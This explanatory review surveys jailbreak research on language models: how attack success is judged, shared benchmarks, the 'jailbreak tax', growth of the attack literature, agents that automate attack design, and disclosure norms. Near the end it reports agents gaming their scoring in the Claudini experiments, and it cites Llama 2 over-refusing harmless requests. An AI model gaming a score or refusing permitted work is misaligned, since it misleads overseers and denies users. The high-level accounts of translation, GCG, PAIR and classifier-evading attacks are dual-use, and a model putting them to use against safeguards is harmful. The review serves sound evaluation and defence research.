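Keyword matching is the judge that takes the least compute. A program searches the response for stock refusal phrases and counts a success if it finds none. Later papers took a list of these phrases from Zou and colleagues, whose own definition of success was stricter.

Suppose a developer has trained a chatbot to refuse questions about baking, and someone translates a request for a sourdough recipe into Zulu. The reply, translated back into English, reads "A recipe for making sourdough bread." Keyword matching counts this as a success because the reply contains no apology, even though it gives no recipe. A page of rambling about how much people love bread would also count as a success. A reply that began "I'm sorry your last loaf went wrong" and then gave a full recipe could count as a refusal.

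In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 requests. One attack translated the requests into four languages with little available text. Keyword matching counted it as successful in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%), the highest rate of the eight attacks. A stricter judge, which looked for specific and convincing content, counted four successes (2.7%), the lowest rate. When the researchers read 50 of the final responses from Vicuna, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

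The stricter judge was not checked against human labels, so the 2.7% figure may be somewhat off. Small models also probably understand Zulu or Hmong much less well than GPT-4 does, but these limitations don't explain the 31 responses as easily.

Keyword matching produces both false positives and false negatives. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) tested it on three kinds of difficult response. It correctly classified 28% of random harmless paragraphs, 35% of harmful passages that answered some other request, and 45% of responses that began with a refusal and then complied. They also found that the length at which researchers cut off the model's response could change the ASR by up to 30%, and earlier papers had no standard length. Presumably a longer response has more room for a phrase on the list.

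In *JailbreakBench*, keyword matching agreed with the majority of three experts on 56% of 300 examples and counted 64% of the harmless ones as jailbreaks. The 64% figure is far above the 23% that Chao and colleagues had found, probably because a third of the examples were harmless questions that a model should answer even though they resemble harmful ones.

### Faults in the request lists

Researchers reused each other's requests as well as each other's judges. The most popular list was AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues had released with their attack. A language model had written its 520 requests, and Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that 24 of them were for bomb-making instructions. Success on that topic alone would add almost five percentage points to an attack's score. Because of the repetition, the list also contains fewer than 520 independent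 tests. Chao and colleagues had already picked out 50 of the requests to avoid near-duplicates, and Nguyen and colleagues used the same 50.

Other lists had different problems. MaliciousInstruct included a question about marijuana edibles, which GPT-4 will discuss without a jailbreak, so every attack appears to work on that question. Shen and colleagues' list included a question about whether the user had cancer "based on these symptoms", but gave no symptoms. Another list included a request for classified information about nuclear weapons, which a model has presumably never seen. When no model could know the answer, any apparent success must be a made-up or evasive response.

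Some of the requests were also for information anyone could look up. One of the researchers behind HarmBench spent ten minutes on Google with 20 requests sampled from each of several lists, and found answers to half of those from AdvBench and 55% of those from MaliciousInstruct. The test was very small, but it raises the question of what an attacker gains from a jailbreak that works on such requests.

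### StrongREJECT

Souly and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to reproduce one of the best-known results of 2023. Yong and colleagues had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time, and had included the beginning of a response that seemed to explain how to make a bomb. The responses Souly and colleagues got were mostly vacuous or incoherent, and the full responses had no usable information about explosives. Yong and colleagues had used annotators rather than keyword matching, but the annotators checked whether each reply was on topic, so a worthless reply could count as a success.

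Souly and colleagues called such results "empty jailbreaks" and built the StrongREJECT benchmark to detect them. They first posted the paper in February 2024, but the results here come from a later revision that includes newer models.

The benchmark has 313 requests in six categories, including disinformation, violence and non-violent crime, with at least 50 in each. The researchers wrote about 70% of them and took the rest from earlier lists, including AdvBench. They checked that major developers prohibited each kind of request and that those developers' latest models refused it. They also required each request to have a verifiable answer that a person with internet access could write up within an hour. This made responses easier to grade and safer to publish, but a high score therefore shows that a model provided information that was already easy to find.

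To grade a response, a language model decides whether it is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

where $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, $s$ is the rating for specificity and $c$ is the rating for convincingness. Subtracting 2 and dividing by 8 puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model does not refuse ($r = 0$) and gives a fairly specific answer ($s = 4$) that is entirely convincing ($c = 5$), the score is $(4+5-2)/8 = 0.875$. A refusal scores zero. So does a rambling non-answer with the lowest rating for both qualities, which keyword matching would have counted as a complete success.

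The formula gives fairly high scores to vague but confident answers. An answer with no specifics can still score 0.5 if it is convincing enough ($s = 1$, $c = 5$). Because the judge rates whether an answer is convincing, a false answer can get full marks if the judge does not notice the mistake.

Souly and colleagues tested the score against human graders. They used 60 of their requests and 17 jailbreaks to collect responses from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. Few of the jailbreaks worked, so to get enough harmful answers they added Dolphin, an open model whose makers had removed its refusal training. Five hired labellers rated each response, and the median rating became the reference. The budget of $2,500 paid for 1,361 labelled responses.

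The scores in this table run from 0 to 1. The last column compares the ranking of jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo with the labellers' ranking, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order.

| Judge | Average bias | Average size of error | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword matching | +0.48 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| Prompted judge from Chao and colleagues | +0.15 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
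| HarmBench | +0.01 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT (prompted model) | +0.01 | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT (small trained model) | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |

Keyword matching overrated responses by nearly half the scale. The negative correlation is worse, because a researcher who used keyword matching to find the best jailbreaks would have tended to pick bad ones.

StrongREJECT did very well and HarmBench was close behind, though StrongREJECT's designers had also written the labellers' task. Most of StrongREJECT's advantage came from recognising worthless responses. It was much better at this than at rating how harmful a partly useful answer was. Among responses that the labellers rated above zero, its average error was 0.20, compared with 0.21 for another prompted judge and 0.37 for keyword matching.

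### Do jailbreaks make models worse?

Souly and colleagues then ran 37 jailbreaks on all 313 requests. Most scored far below the success rates reported in the papers that introduced them, and on GPT-4o only two averaged above 0.5. The best were Chao and colleagues' PAIR and a method that uses a second model to make requests more persuasive. But an attacker who could use whichever of the 37 worked best on each request would average 0.95 or more on all three models tested.

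The low averages could mean that the models were refusing, or that they were trying to answer and doing it badly. To find out which, Souly and colleagues ran two experiments in which refusal could play little part. They sent the jailbroken requests to Dolphin, a model that answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak, and they gave GPT-4o 171 harmless multiple-choice questions from a standard test of general knowledge, with the jailbreaks applied. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that had produced the fewest refusals from ordinary models tended to produce the worst answers.

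Souly and colleagues concluded that jailbreaks which get past refusal training tend to reduce a model's abilities. Their experiments show that many published attacks make models perform worse, but they are weaker evidence about why, because the researchers measured refusals for this comparison by keyword matching. An attack that merely confuses a model will produce few stock refusals and many poor answers, so it adds to the correlation between fewer refusals and worse answers without overcoming any refusal training.

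### Two shared benchmarks

StrongREJECT provided requests and a judge. HarmBench, also from February 2024, and JailbreakBench, from that spring, were meant to standardize more of the experiment.

Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine ways of testing attacks in earlier papers, with so little overlap that nobody could say which attacks were best. Their benchmark has 510 requests, of which 110 include an image. Another 100 come with background material, such as a description of a particular person to deceive, so their answers are almost impossible to find with a search engine. They wanted many requests for which a model would give an attacker real help, whereas Souly and colleagues had chosen requests with easily available answers.

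HarmBench fixed the length of every response at 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and trained an open model, Llama 2, as the judge. This judge agreed with human labels 93% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-4 using Chao and colleagues' instructions and 70% for keyword matching. HarmBench also reserved 410 of its requests for final tests and provided a second judge for developing attacks. The second judge addressed a flaw in some earlier work, including PAIR, which had used the same judge to guide the attack and to grade it. An attack developed that way may score well by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

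Under these rules, Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attacks on 33 models and defences. Every attack did badly on at least one model, and all the models were vulnerable to at least one attack. Within a family of models, larger ones were no harder to jailbreak than smaller ones, contrary to what Ganguli and colleagues had found in 2022. Resistance to attack varied much more between families, which suggests that a developer's training methods matter more than model size.

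They also used the benchmark to test a defence. They trained a small open model against a continually updated set of Zou and colleagues' GCG attacks. GCG then succeeded against it 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% against the smallest Llama 2. The training helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, so testing only GCG would have made the defence look stronger than it was.

*JailbreakBench* has only 100 harmful requests, 55 of them new, but it pairs each with a harmless request on the same topic. A model that refuses everything is immune to jailbreaks, so the harmless requests test whether a model refuses too much. Llama 2, one of the hardest models to jailbreak in the papers of the time, refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, while Vicuna refused 9%.

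JailbreakBench also has a public archive of the prompts and responses behind each result. Many papers had kept their prompts private to avoid helping attackers, so nobody else could check whether their successes were real. Anyone can regrade an archived response with a better judge. JailbreakBench's own judge was Llama-3-70B, another open model, which agreed with the experts 91% of the time. GPT-4 did about as well, but OpenAI could change or withdraw it.

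JailbreakBench reported lower success rates for GCG than earlier papers had, and attributed the difference mainly to harder requests and a more cautious judge. Even with better grading, a newer attack that combined a hand-written template with random search reached a 78% success rate on GPT-4.

Neither benchmark settled what counts as a successful jailbreak. HarmBench counts any clear attempt at the request, even if the answer is wrong or the code does not run, because otherwise a model could seem safer just by being less competent. That rule is right for testing whether refusal training works, but it does not measure how much a jailbreak helps an attacker.

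HarmBench's main comparison also left out the filters that developers put around their models. JailbreakBench included some simple defences, but tested them only with prompts built against undefended models, so none of the attacks was adaptive. JailbreakBench also used only text, and did not let attackers edit a model's standing instructions or write the beginning of its reply. By default it cut responses off at 150 tokens, less than a third of HarmBench's limit. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) points out that HarmBench standardized requests and judges but not which variant of an attack a paper reports.

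### The jailbreak tax

Judging whether an answer is useful is hard in a subject such as virology, because most human graders do not know enough to spot a serious mistake, and the judging model may miss it too. Graders also cannot tell from the answer alone whether the model could have done better without the jailbreak.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around both problems by using questions with known answers. They took school mathematics problems, made models refuse to do mathematics, jailbroke the models, and checked the arithmetic. They did the same with multiple-choice questions about biosecurity. The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's original accuracy that disappears:

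$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

Jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions the model answered, so refusals do not affect it. Llama 3.1 70B originally got 94% of the school problems right. PAIR's tax on these problems was 91%, so the model was right only about 8% of the time when PAIR got it to answer.

Nikolić and colleagues tested eight attacks, which varied widely in how much they reduced the model's accuracy. Filling the prompt with many examples of compliance reduced accuracy very little, but it worked less than 20% of the time on the biosecurity questions. PAIR and a related attack were among the most damaging to accuracy. How often an attack worked had no clear relationship to how much accuracy was lost, so a success rate is a poor guide to the quality of the answers. The loss was not consistently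 greater on harder mathematics or in smaller models, even though the Llama 3.1 models ranged from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

Some of the attacks barely reduced accuracy, which shows that the losses under other attacks came from the attacks themselves and not from teaching the model to refuse. In most of the experiments, however, the refusals were artificial, because the model refused mathematics only after an added instruction or a short round of extra training. To test real refusal training, the researchers rewrote the problems to count bombs instead of apples, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused most of them. PAIR got an answer over 99% of the time. The largest loss of accuracy from any attack was 26%, much smaller than the losses on Llama but still significant.

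PAIR was among the best attacks in StrongREJECT but among the worst in the tests by Nikolić and colleagues. The tasks probably explain most of the difference. PAIR rewrites the request, which can still produce a useful answer to a general question, but changing one detail of a mathematics problem changes its answer. They told PAIR's attacking model to change only the text around the question, but the jailbreak tax remained high. StrongREJECT also gives higher scores to convincing answers, and a worked solution can be convincing despite a mistake in the middle.

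By 2026 the jailbreak tax seemed to offer much less protection. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice biology questions. They tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6, with its reasoning set to the maximum, lost 7.7%.

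The two papers tested different attacks, so this result does not necessarily contradict the earlier finding that larger models were no more resistant. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 used a cipher or some other encoding, which stronger models were better at decoding. None of the 28 needed a second language model to rewrite the question, so Zhu and colleagues did not test attacks like PAIR, which was among the most effective in the earlier study.

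The loss in performance was larger for questions that needed reasoning. The average loss across the models was 21.8% on the question set that depended most on reasoning and 12.0% on the one that depended least. In a preliminary test on a multi-step task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40%. So a jailbreak may still hinder someone who wants the model to do a long task, even if it barely affects answers to factual questions.

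Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to assume, when assessing risk, that a jailbroken model will be less capable. That seems right, since the strongest attack they tested lowered Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%. But the evidence comes only from Anthropic's models answering harmless questions, and most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer got past the company's filters.

### Testing the judges against each other

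The StrongREJECT, HarmBench and JailbreakBench papers each compared judges, and in each comparison the judge that the paper introduced or chose did best. The papers used different examples and somewhat different definitions of success. HarmBench's judge agreed with humans on 93% of HarmBench's own examples but on only 78% of JailbreakBench's, where it mistook many harmless answers for jailbreaks.

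*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, September 2026) compared six widely used judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. Three were the judges from StrongREJECT, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. The others were JailbreakRadar, JailMeter and JADES, which breaks a request into smaller questions and scores how well the response answers each one. All but HarmBench's judge need a general-purpose language model, and Mu used the same one for all five so that differences between their results would come from their methods.

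One set, JailbreakQR, has 400 responses, including refusals, from four models, two of which are GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If annotators had marked a response as partly successful, Mu counted it as a success. JADES matched the annotators' labels on 92.3% of the responses, StrongREJECT on 89.5% and HarmBench on 88.3%. JADES counted 5.8% of the failures as successes, the lowest rate of the six judges. JailbreakBench had the worst F1 score, 81.2%, compared with 92.5% for JADES. F1 combines the share of a judge's reported successes that are real with the share of real successes that it finds.

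The other set, JailMeter-Eva, is harder because its 330 responses from GPT-4o mini include no outright refusals. JADES did best again, with 95.2% agreement and an F1 of 89.3%, followed by StrongREJECT with 93.0% and 85.0%.

The same group created JADES and JailbreakQR, so JADES's lead on JailbreakQR could partly reflect a shared definition of success. Its lead on JailMeter-Eva, which a different group created, is stronger evidence. Both sets are in English. The judges all ran on the same model, so the scores compare their methods rather than the judges as released. JailbreakBench's judge, for instance, normally runs on Llama-3-70B and might do better with it.

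Agreement can also make a judge look better than it is. Only 73 of the 330 responses in JailMeter-Eva were successes, so a judge that called everything a failure would agree with the annotators 78% of the time, not far below JailbreakBench's 85.5%. JailbreakBench's other scores imply that its judge found about 55 of the 73 successes and wrongly counted about 30 failures as successes. That gives a total of about 85 successes and an ASR of 26%, which is close to the annotators' 22% even though the judge was wrong about 48 responses.

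## 2024 and 2025: the literature multiplies and researchers question its value

While a few groups built better judges and shared benchmarks, many more published new attacks. Nobody has an exact count of jailbreak papers, but the partial counts all rise steeply after 2023.

The widest count covers all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to 2026 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. A language model classified 2,328 of the papers as AI safety based on their titles and abstracts.

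| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Between 2023 and 2025 the conferences nearly doubled in size, while the number of safety papers rose more than sevenfold. Most of the growth came from outside the organisations that specialise in AI safety. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were linked to an organisation or funder on a list of those in the field. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with available text were, although the list was incomplete.

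Over the whole period, the same model classified 286 safety papers as red teaming and 298 as adversarial robustness, which concerns how well a model withstands inputs designed to make it fail. Together they make up a quarter of the safety papers. But not all of these papers attack closed models, and adversarial robustness was already the largest safety subject before ChatGPT came out. The count also depends on one model's classification of abstracts, and it leaves out rejected papers, preprints and everything published at security conferences.

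### Counting jailbreaks

In *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks counted attacks on language models specifically. They took 932 preprints from a database kept by Promptfoo, which sells tools for testing language models, and had a language model list every attack each paper mentioned. Jailbreaks came up in 712 of the papers, though some of those papers only used a known jailbreak for comparison.

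Promptfoo's database had three papers from the first half of 2023 and 305 from the first half of 2026. The 2026 figure is probably too low because Iyer and colleagues consulted the database on 10 April, before the half-year ended. The 2023 figure is probably also too low, since the database favours recent work and Promptfoo does not publish its inclusion rules. When Iyer and colleagues checked the database against an independent survey, they found only 8 of the survey's 26 relevant attack papers. The hundredfold increase is therefore unreliable, but the true number of attack papers is probably well above 932.

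In *Security Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Singh and Gupta (2026) found 410 papers indexed in Scopus and Web of Science, nearly all from 2022 to 2025. Their count excludes papers that exist only as preprints. The number of papers grew by an average of 114% a year, but there were so few in 2022 that a handful more or fewer in that year would change the rate a lot. The search also covered subjects such as leaks of training data, but "jailbreak" was among the most prominent keywords, and the most cited paper was the one by Wei and colleagues. Most of the 1,493 authors had written only one or two of the papers.

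It is harder to say how much of this work was new. Iyer and colleagues reduced 6,366 mentions of attacks to 2,521 distinct attacks, partly by merging different names for the same attack. GCG alone appeared under 29 names in 376 papers. They report that 27% of the attacks in papers from late 2023 were new and that the share then settled at about 18%. Their totals suggest that they divided new attacks by all mentions. A paper that introduces one attack usually mentions several old ones for comparison, so the share of papers that introduced a new attack was probably higher than these percentages.

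The number of attacks in the same category is a better sign of small variations. Iyer and colleagues filed 67 distinct attacks under GCG and 57 under the approach used by PAIR, in which one model repeatedly refines prompts for another. They thought both categories should be divided further, so the attacks within each were closely related but not identical.

The literature slowly broadened. In late 2023, 92% of the distinct attacks aimed to get forbidden text out of a model. By early 2026 the share had fallen to 74%, as more papers studied how to take over AI agents and the tools they use.

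### Why attacks were easier to publish

Zhang (2026) argues in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that the field rewards research on attacks more than research on defences. Zhang sorted the papers cited in 16 surveys of AI security and privacy and, after removing duplicates, counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1.

Security venues published 2.10 attack papers for every defence paper, compared with 1.12 at AI venues. Computer-vision conferences, which leaned heavily towards attacks, raised the AI figure. NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML each had slightly more defence papers than attack papers.

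These figures cover much more than jailbreaks, including facial recognition and model theft, and they depend heavily on the choice of surveys. One survey, on black-box attacks, cites 172 attack papers and five defence papers. Another, on mathematically guaranteed robustness, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. With duplicates included, the overall ratio of attack to defence papers is 1.40. It drops to 1.10 without the black-box survey and rises to 1.92 without the robustness survey.

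The evidence on whether jailbreak research leans towards attacks or defences is mixed. The only jailbreak survey among the 16 cites 35 attack papers and 58 defence papers, but it covers guardrails, which are a defence. Zhang also counted papers in 21 other surveys, three of them about jailbreaks. Two of these include more attack papers than defence papers (53 to 30 and 41 to 8), and the third includes more defence papers (31 to 25).

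Zhang's reasons for expecting an imbalance are more persuasive than the ratios. An attack paper only has to show that one version of one model fails, while a defence paper has to show that the defence works across many models and against attackers who adapt to it, without making the models much less useful. Even then, someone may break the defence soon after publication.

Defenses can also take more work than attacks. Academics can often show in a laboratory that a system is vulnerable, but securing it may require engineering inside the product. This is especially true of closed models such as GPT-4, which academics can jailbreak from outside but cannot add safeguards to. The companies that can add them may have good reasons to keep the details private, so the published literature probably understates how much defensive work goes on.

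Still, Zhang has no figures for the papers that conferences rejected. If researchers submitted twice as many attack papers to security conferences, the ratio there would be about two to one even if reviewers had no preference.

Zhang also considers two reasons the imbalance might not be a problem. The first is that researchers may need to find out how systems fail before they can protect them. Zhang accepts this for newer subjects, but points out that the gap was widest from 2017 to 2022, when AI security was already maturing. The second is that plenty of defences may exist but few reach real products, in which case more papers would not help much. Zhang partly agrees and wants more support for deployment, but argues that defences known only to companies do not add to shared knowledge.

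### "Do not write that jailbreak paper"

In the April 2025 essay *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, ETH Zurich researcher Rando asked other researchers to stop writing most of these papers. Rando also presented the essay at ICLR that year.

Rando treats jailbreaks as a way to test refusal training. On this view, the first jailbreak papers were valuable because they showed that the training could fail, and GCG and the use of one model to attack another were valuable because they were new ways to find failures on a large scale. Rando argues that most papers since then have only raised success rates slightly.

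In the essay, Rando compares this to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which research groups competed for years to classify images more accurately. In the typical paper Rando describes, researchers slightly alter a method already known to work against certain models and gain five percentage points. Rando argues that such gains matter little because people who test robustness still use the original GCG rather than its improved successors.

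A five-point gain may not be real. In one comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, one attack led another by 32 points but trailed it by 50 when both were limited to five tries per request.

Rando also draws a comparison with buffer overflows, in which a program copies more data into a piece of memory than will fit, and the excess can overwrite whatever controls the program's next step. *Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit* explained the technique to a wide audience in 1996. Rando says that security researchers did not follow it with hundreds of academic papers that each presented another overflow, and that the contributions that mattered were fundamentally new ways to exploit the weakness and general protections against it, such as placing parts of a program at unpredictable locations in memory.

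The comparison is limited because those protections made whole classes of overflow harder to exploit, and in 2025 nobody had anything similar for refusal training. Developers also replace their models often, so somebody has to keep testing old attacks on new ones. But this testing does not require a new attack each time, so Rando's main point still holds.

Rando then argues that a jailbreak paper deserves a place at a main conference if it finds a weakness in a model or defence that is supposed to be robust, using requests that the developer's policy actually forbids. For example, Rando would consider an attack worth publishing if it reliably got past Circuit Breakers, a defence that tries to interrupt a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text.

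Rando argues that a paper should not build on a weakness researchers already know about. They know that role-play and encodings can work, so another fictional scenario or encoding adds little. A small change that gets an old attack past a patch also adds little, because they know that patches leave the underlying weakness in place. Rando is more welcoming to papers on new kinds of systems, such as models that accept images or agents that can take actions.

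These tests are harder to apply than they look. PAIR mostly automated role-play, yet Rando counts such attacks as an advance. In October 2023, a strict reviewer might have rejected the paper on translating requests into Zulu as just one more encoding, although it revealed a serious gap in the safeguards.

Rando advises researchers to avoid new jailbreaks by default and work on larger problems, above all how to make models reliably behave as people want. Rando also asks researchers who propose defences to test them to a high standard.

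### The objections

After the essay had circulated for some time, Rando added a section on objections to it. One is that researchers are poor judges of their own work. Any of them can read the essay and decide that their own jailbreak paper is the exception, so reviewers should help make that decision. Rando agrees but thinks the essay may still prompt people to reflect, and advises them to talk to outsiders while planning a project.

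Other colleagues defended incremental work, arguing that small projects bring people into the field and build knowledge that may later lead to a breakthrough. Rando also largely agrees, but would prefer people to learn on problems where an extra researcher makes more difference.

Much depends on what these researchers would otherwise have done, which nobody has measured. A student who doesn't develop another role-play attack might study a more important problem. But outsiders had so little access to closed models that the realistic alternatives for many students were to work on an open model or leave the subject.

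The last objection is that systems are getting harder to jailbreak. Rando accepts this, but attributes most of the improvement to closed products with many components, whose workings outsiders cannot see. These products protect users from some existing risks, but their opacity makes it harder to tell whether anyone is solving the underlying problem. Rando also says that people have broken every available system in some way.

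Rando, Zhang and two colleagues had already made a broader version of this argument that February, in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025). They point out that a decade of work had made slow progress even on "toy" problems, such as protecting models against very small changes to their input. Researchers then moved on to language models, where the problems are less clearly defined and success is harder to measure.

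There is no sign that the essay slowed publication. About a third of the papers that Iyer and colleagues collected date from the first months of 2026, although their database favours recent work.

### Treading water

In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) worried more about whether anyone could measure progress than about novelty. Over the previous decade, researchers had proposed many defences for image classifiers, and later work broke more than 50 that had appeared at leading conferences, often with attacks that already existed when the defences were published. Schwinn and colleagues blame a narrow focus on better benchmark numbers without careful testing, and warn that research on language models risks "treading water" in the same way.

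They expect it to be worse this time because the problem is less clearly defined. In a typical test of an image classifier, the attacker could change each pixel only slightly and succeeded if the label changed. An attacker can send a language model almost any text, and people may disagree about whether the reply is harmful.

Benchmarks also mix kinds of harm that developers treat differently. Some count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, but not every developer has trained its models to refuse to do that. A model can therefore get a worse score because its developer made a different choice, even if no attack has defeated a safeguard. Schwinn and colleagues propose testing each kind of harm separately.

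Their third complaint is that developers change closed models often and may withdraw old versions, so an experiment may be impossible to repeat a year later. Some closed models became resistant to Zou and colleagues' strings soon after the paper came out, but outsiders could not tell whether the developers had fixed the weakness or just added a filter. Schwinn and colleagues want academics to put less effort into getting the highest success rate against the latest closed model. They think universities are better placed to establish reliable findings on open models and to test companies' claims independently.

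They also suggest simpler experiments. For example, researchers could train a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives a particular hidden input. The researchers would then know that a successful attack was possible and could check for success without a judge. For work on closed models, they ask companies to keep fixed versions available to researchers for a guaranteed period.

Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that simple experiments can mislead. A real attacker has to deal with filters and account monitoring as well as the model, so progress on a toy problem could create a false sense of security. People working on real models have also found that simple rewordings that automated attacks had missed can defeat refusal training. And open models may always lag behind closed ones, in which case academics could spend years rediscovering mistakes that companies already know about.

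Rando's advice on closed models differs somewhat from that of Schwinn and colleagues, since Rando encourages work on new commercial systems. Which advice is better depends on the claim. If a paper reports an entirely new kind of failure, it matters a great deal whether that failure affects the products people use. But an open model that never changes is a much better place to test a claim that one attack is five points better than another.

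### Agents that improve attacks

Schwinn and colleagues doubted that outsiders would check new defences for language models as thoroughly as they had checked those for image classifiers, because language models are expensive to run and good attacks took a lot of human effort. AI agents have since taken over some of that work.

*AutoAdvExBench* (2025) was an early test of whether agents could do this kind of research. Agents had to break published defences for image classifiers without help, and the best agent succeeded 21% of the time.

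*Claudini* (2026) used agents to write new attack algorithms. The researchers gave agents such as Claude Opus 4.6 the code and results for 33 published attacks, along with a fixed computing budget, and told them to keep looking for better attacks. All the attacks needed access to a model's weights.

In one experiment, the researchers targeted an open safeguard classifier from OpenAI. They tested the attacks on 40 requests that the agent had not seen, all about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best published attack got 48% of the requests past the classifier, and the agent's best attack got 80% through.

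In another experiment, the agents developed attacks on small models, with the goal of making the model produce a random string of text. The researchers then tried these attacks on a much larger model that its makers had trained to ignore instructions hidden in the material it reads. The best ones succeeded in all 50 test cases, while the best published attack succeeded in 82%, even after the researchers had tuned its settings.

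That exercise resembles what Schwinn and colleagues had recommended, because anyone can check the answer without a judge. The results carried over to a different task and a model from another family, which is good evidence that simple exercises can lead to attacks that work elsewhere.

The agents made most of their progress by combining parts of published attacks and adjusting the settings. New ideas were rare, and the researchers saw no fundamentally new algorithm. They conclude that AI agents can automate incremental safety and security research.

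If so, a paper that merges two known attacks and gains a few points is worth less than it was in 2023. In the main experiment, an agent tried about 100 such variations in a single run. *Claudini* also raises doubts about some published gains. When the researchers tuned the settings of one of the strongest existing attacks, its average error on the practice exercise fell by more than half. A new attack that beats an untuned old one may owe its lead to tuning, so the researchers ask anyone proposing an attack to tune the older ones just as carefully.

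But the agents needed the incremental papers. When the researchers gave Opus 4.6 only GCG and an internet connection, its lowest error on the exercise was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had all 33 attacks. This supports the colleagues who told Rando that small contributions add up, but it doesn't show that all 33 were needed, since the agent's best attack drew mainly on two of them.

The agents also chased scores, much as Rando accuses researchers of doing. Late in one run, Claude stopped improving its algorithm and began exploiting the scoring, for instance by trying many random starting points and reusing its previous best answer. Its score on the practice request rose sharply, but the attack did no better on new requests. Within eight attempts, an agent using GPT-5.5 found a shortcut that satisfied the exercise without improving the attack, and the researchers told the agent to stop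 using it.

*Claudini* covers only white-box attacks, which nobody outside the company can run directly on a closed model. Wei and colleagues discovered a new kind of weakness, but *Claudini* does not show an agent doing so. The paper describes its results as a lower bound, partly because its set-up made the agents run a complete attack to test each idea, and more capable agents have come out since.

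They also suggest a way to use incremental attacks without writing a new paper for each one. Researchers should let agents try to break a defence before claiming that it is robust.

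## 2023 to 2026: how findings reached developers and what they did with them

Only the developer of a closed model can change its safeguards, as with OpenAI and GPT-4, so a jailbreak paper can make the model safer only if the developer learns of the attack and acts on it. In 2023 researchers had no agreed way to report jailbreaks, and finding one usually broke the developer's rules.

### Telling the company first

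Security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually report it privately and give the company time to fix it, often 90 days, before publishing. Some jailbreak researchers did much the same. Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing the GCG attack in July 2023.

A waiting period before publication works less well for jailbreaks than for ordinary software flaws. Programmers can often fix faulty code within 90 days. Developers can block a particular jailbreak prompt even faster, but nobody knows how to remove the weakness in refusal training that let it work, so the waiting period mostly protects users from the prompts in the report.

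*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that in March 2024 researchers still had very different impressions of whether and when to warn a company, and whether to release their prompts. Some companies were much more likely than others to reply. Cautious researchers sometimes shared their findings only with close contacts, which kept the attacks from criminals but also prevented others from checking the results. The paper's 23 co-authors included Chao, Robey and Yong, who had all published jailbreaks the year before.

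These observations come from informal discussions among the co-authors and their colleagues. The co-authors acknowledge that these discussions leave out anyone who was too worried to do the research.

### Testing against the rules

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all prohibited jailbreaking in their terms of service, and none clearly said when research would be exempt. Chao and colleagues' experiment involved up to 9,000 attempts to get around a single model's safeguards (100 requests with 90 tries each).

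Companies enforced these rules unevenly. Longpre and colleagues thought OpenAI was often lax, but they knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They kept most of the details private to protect the people involved. The one case they named was that of an artist whom Midjourney repeatedly suspended for testing whether its image generator copied existing work. Lost subscriptions soon add up to hundreds of dollars, but losing access probably matters more to a university group, since its other projects may depend on the same account.

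Researchers also faced a more remote risk of being sued. US law allows companies to sue people for unauthorised access to a computer, and it was unclear how this applied to someone who had an account but used it to attack the model. Longpre and colleagues point out that OpenAI had alleged that The New York Times's research into its model amounted to hacking when it tried to get a copyright case dismissed. In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre mentions the more ordinary worry that researchers may want a job at the company they are testing.

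None of this prevented the boom in jailbreak papers, but it may have affected what went into them. Longpre and colleagues describe an incentive to study milder attacks and avoid more dangerous ones, which is the opposite of what a developer should want from outside testers.

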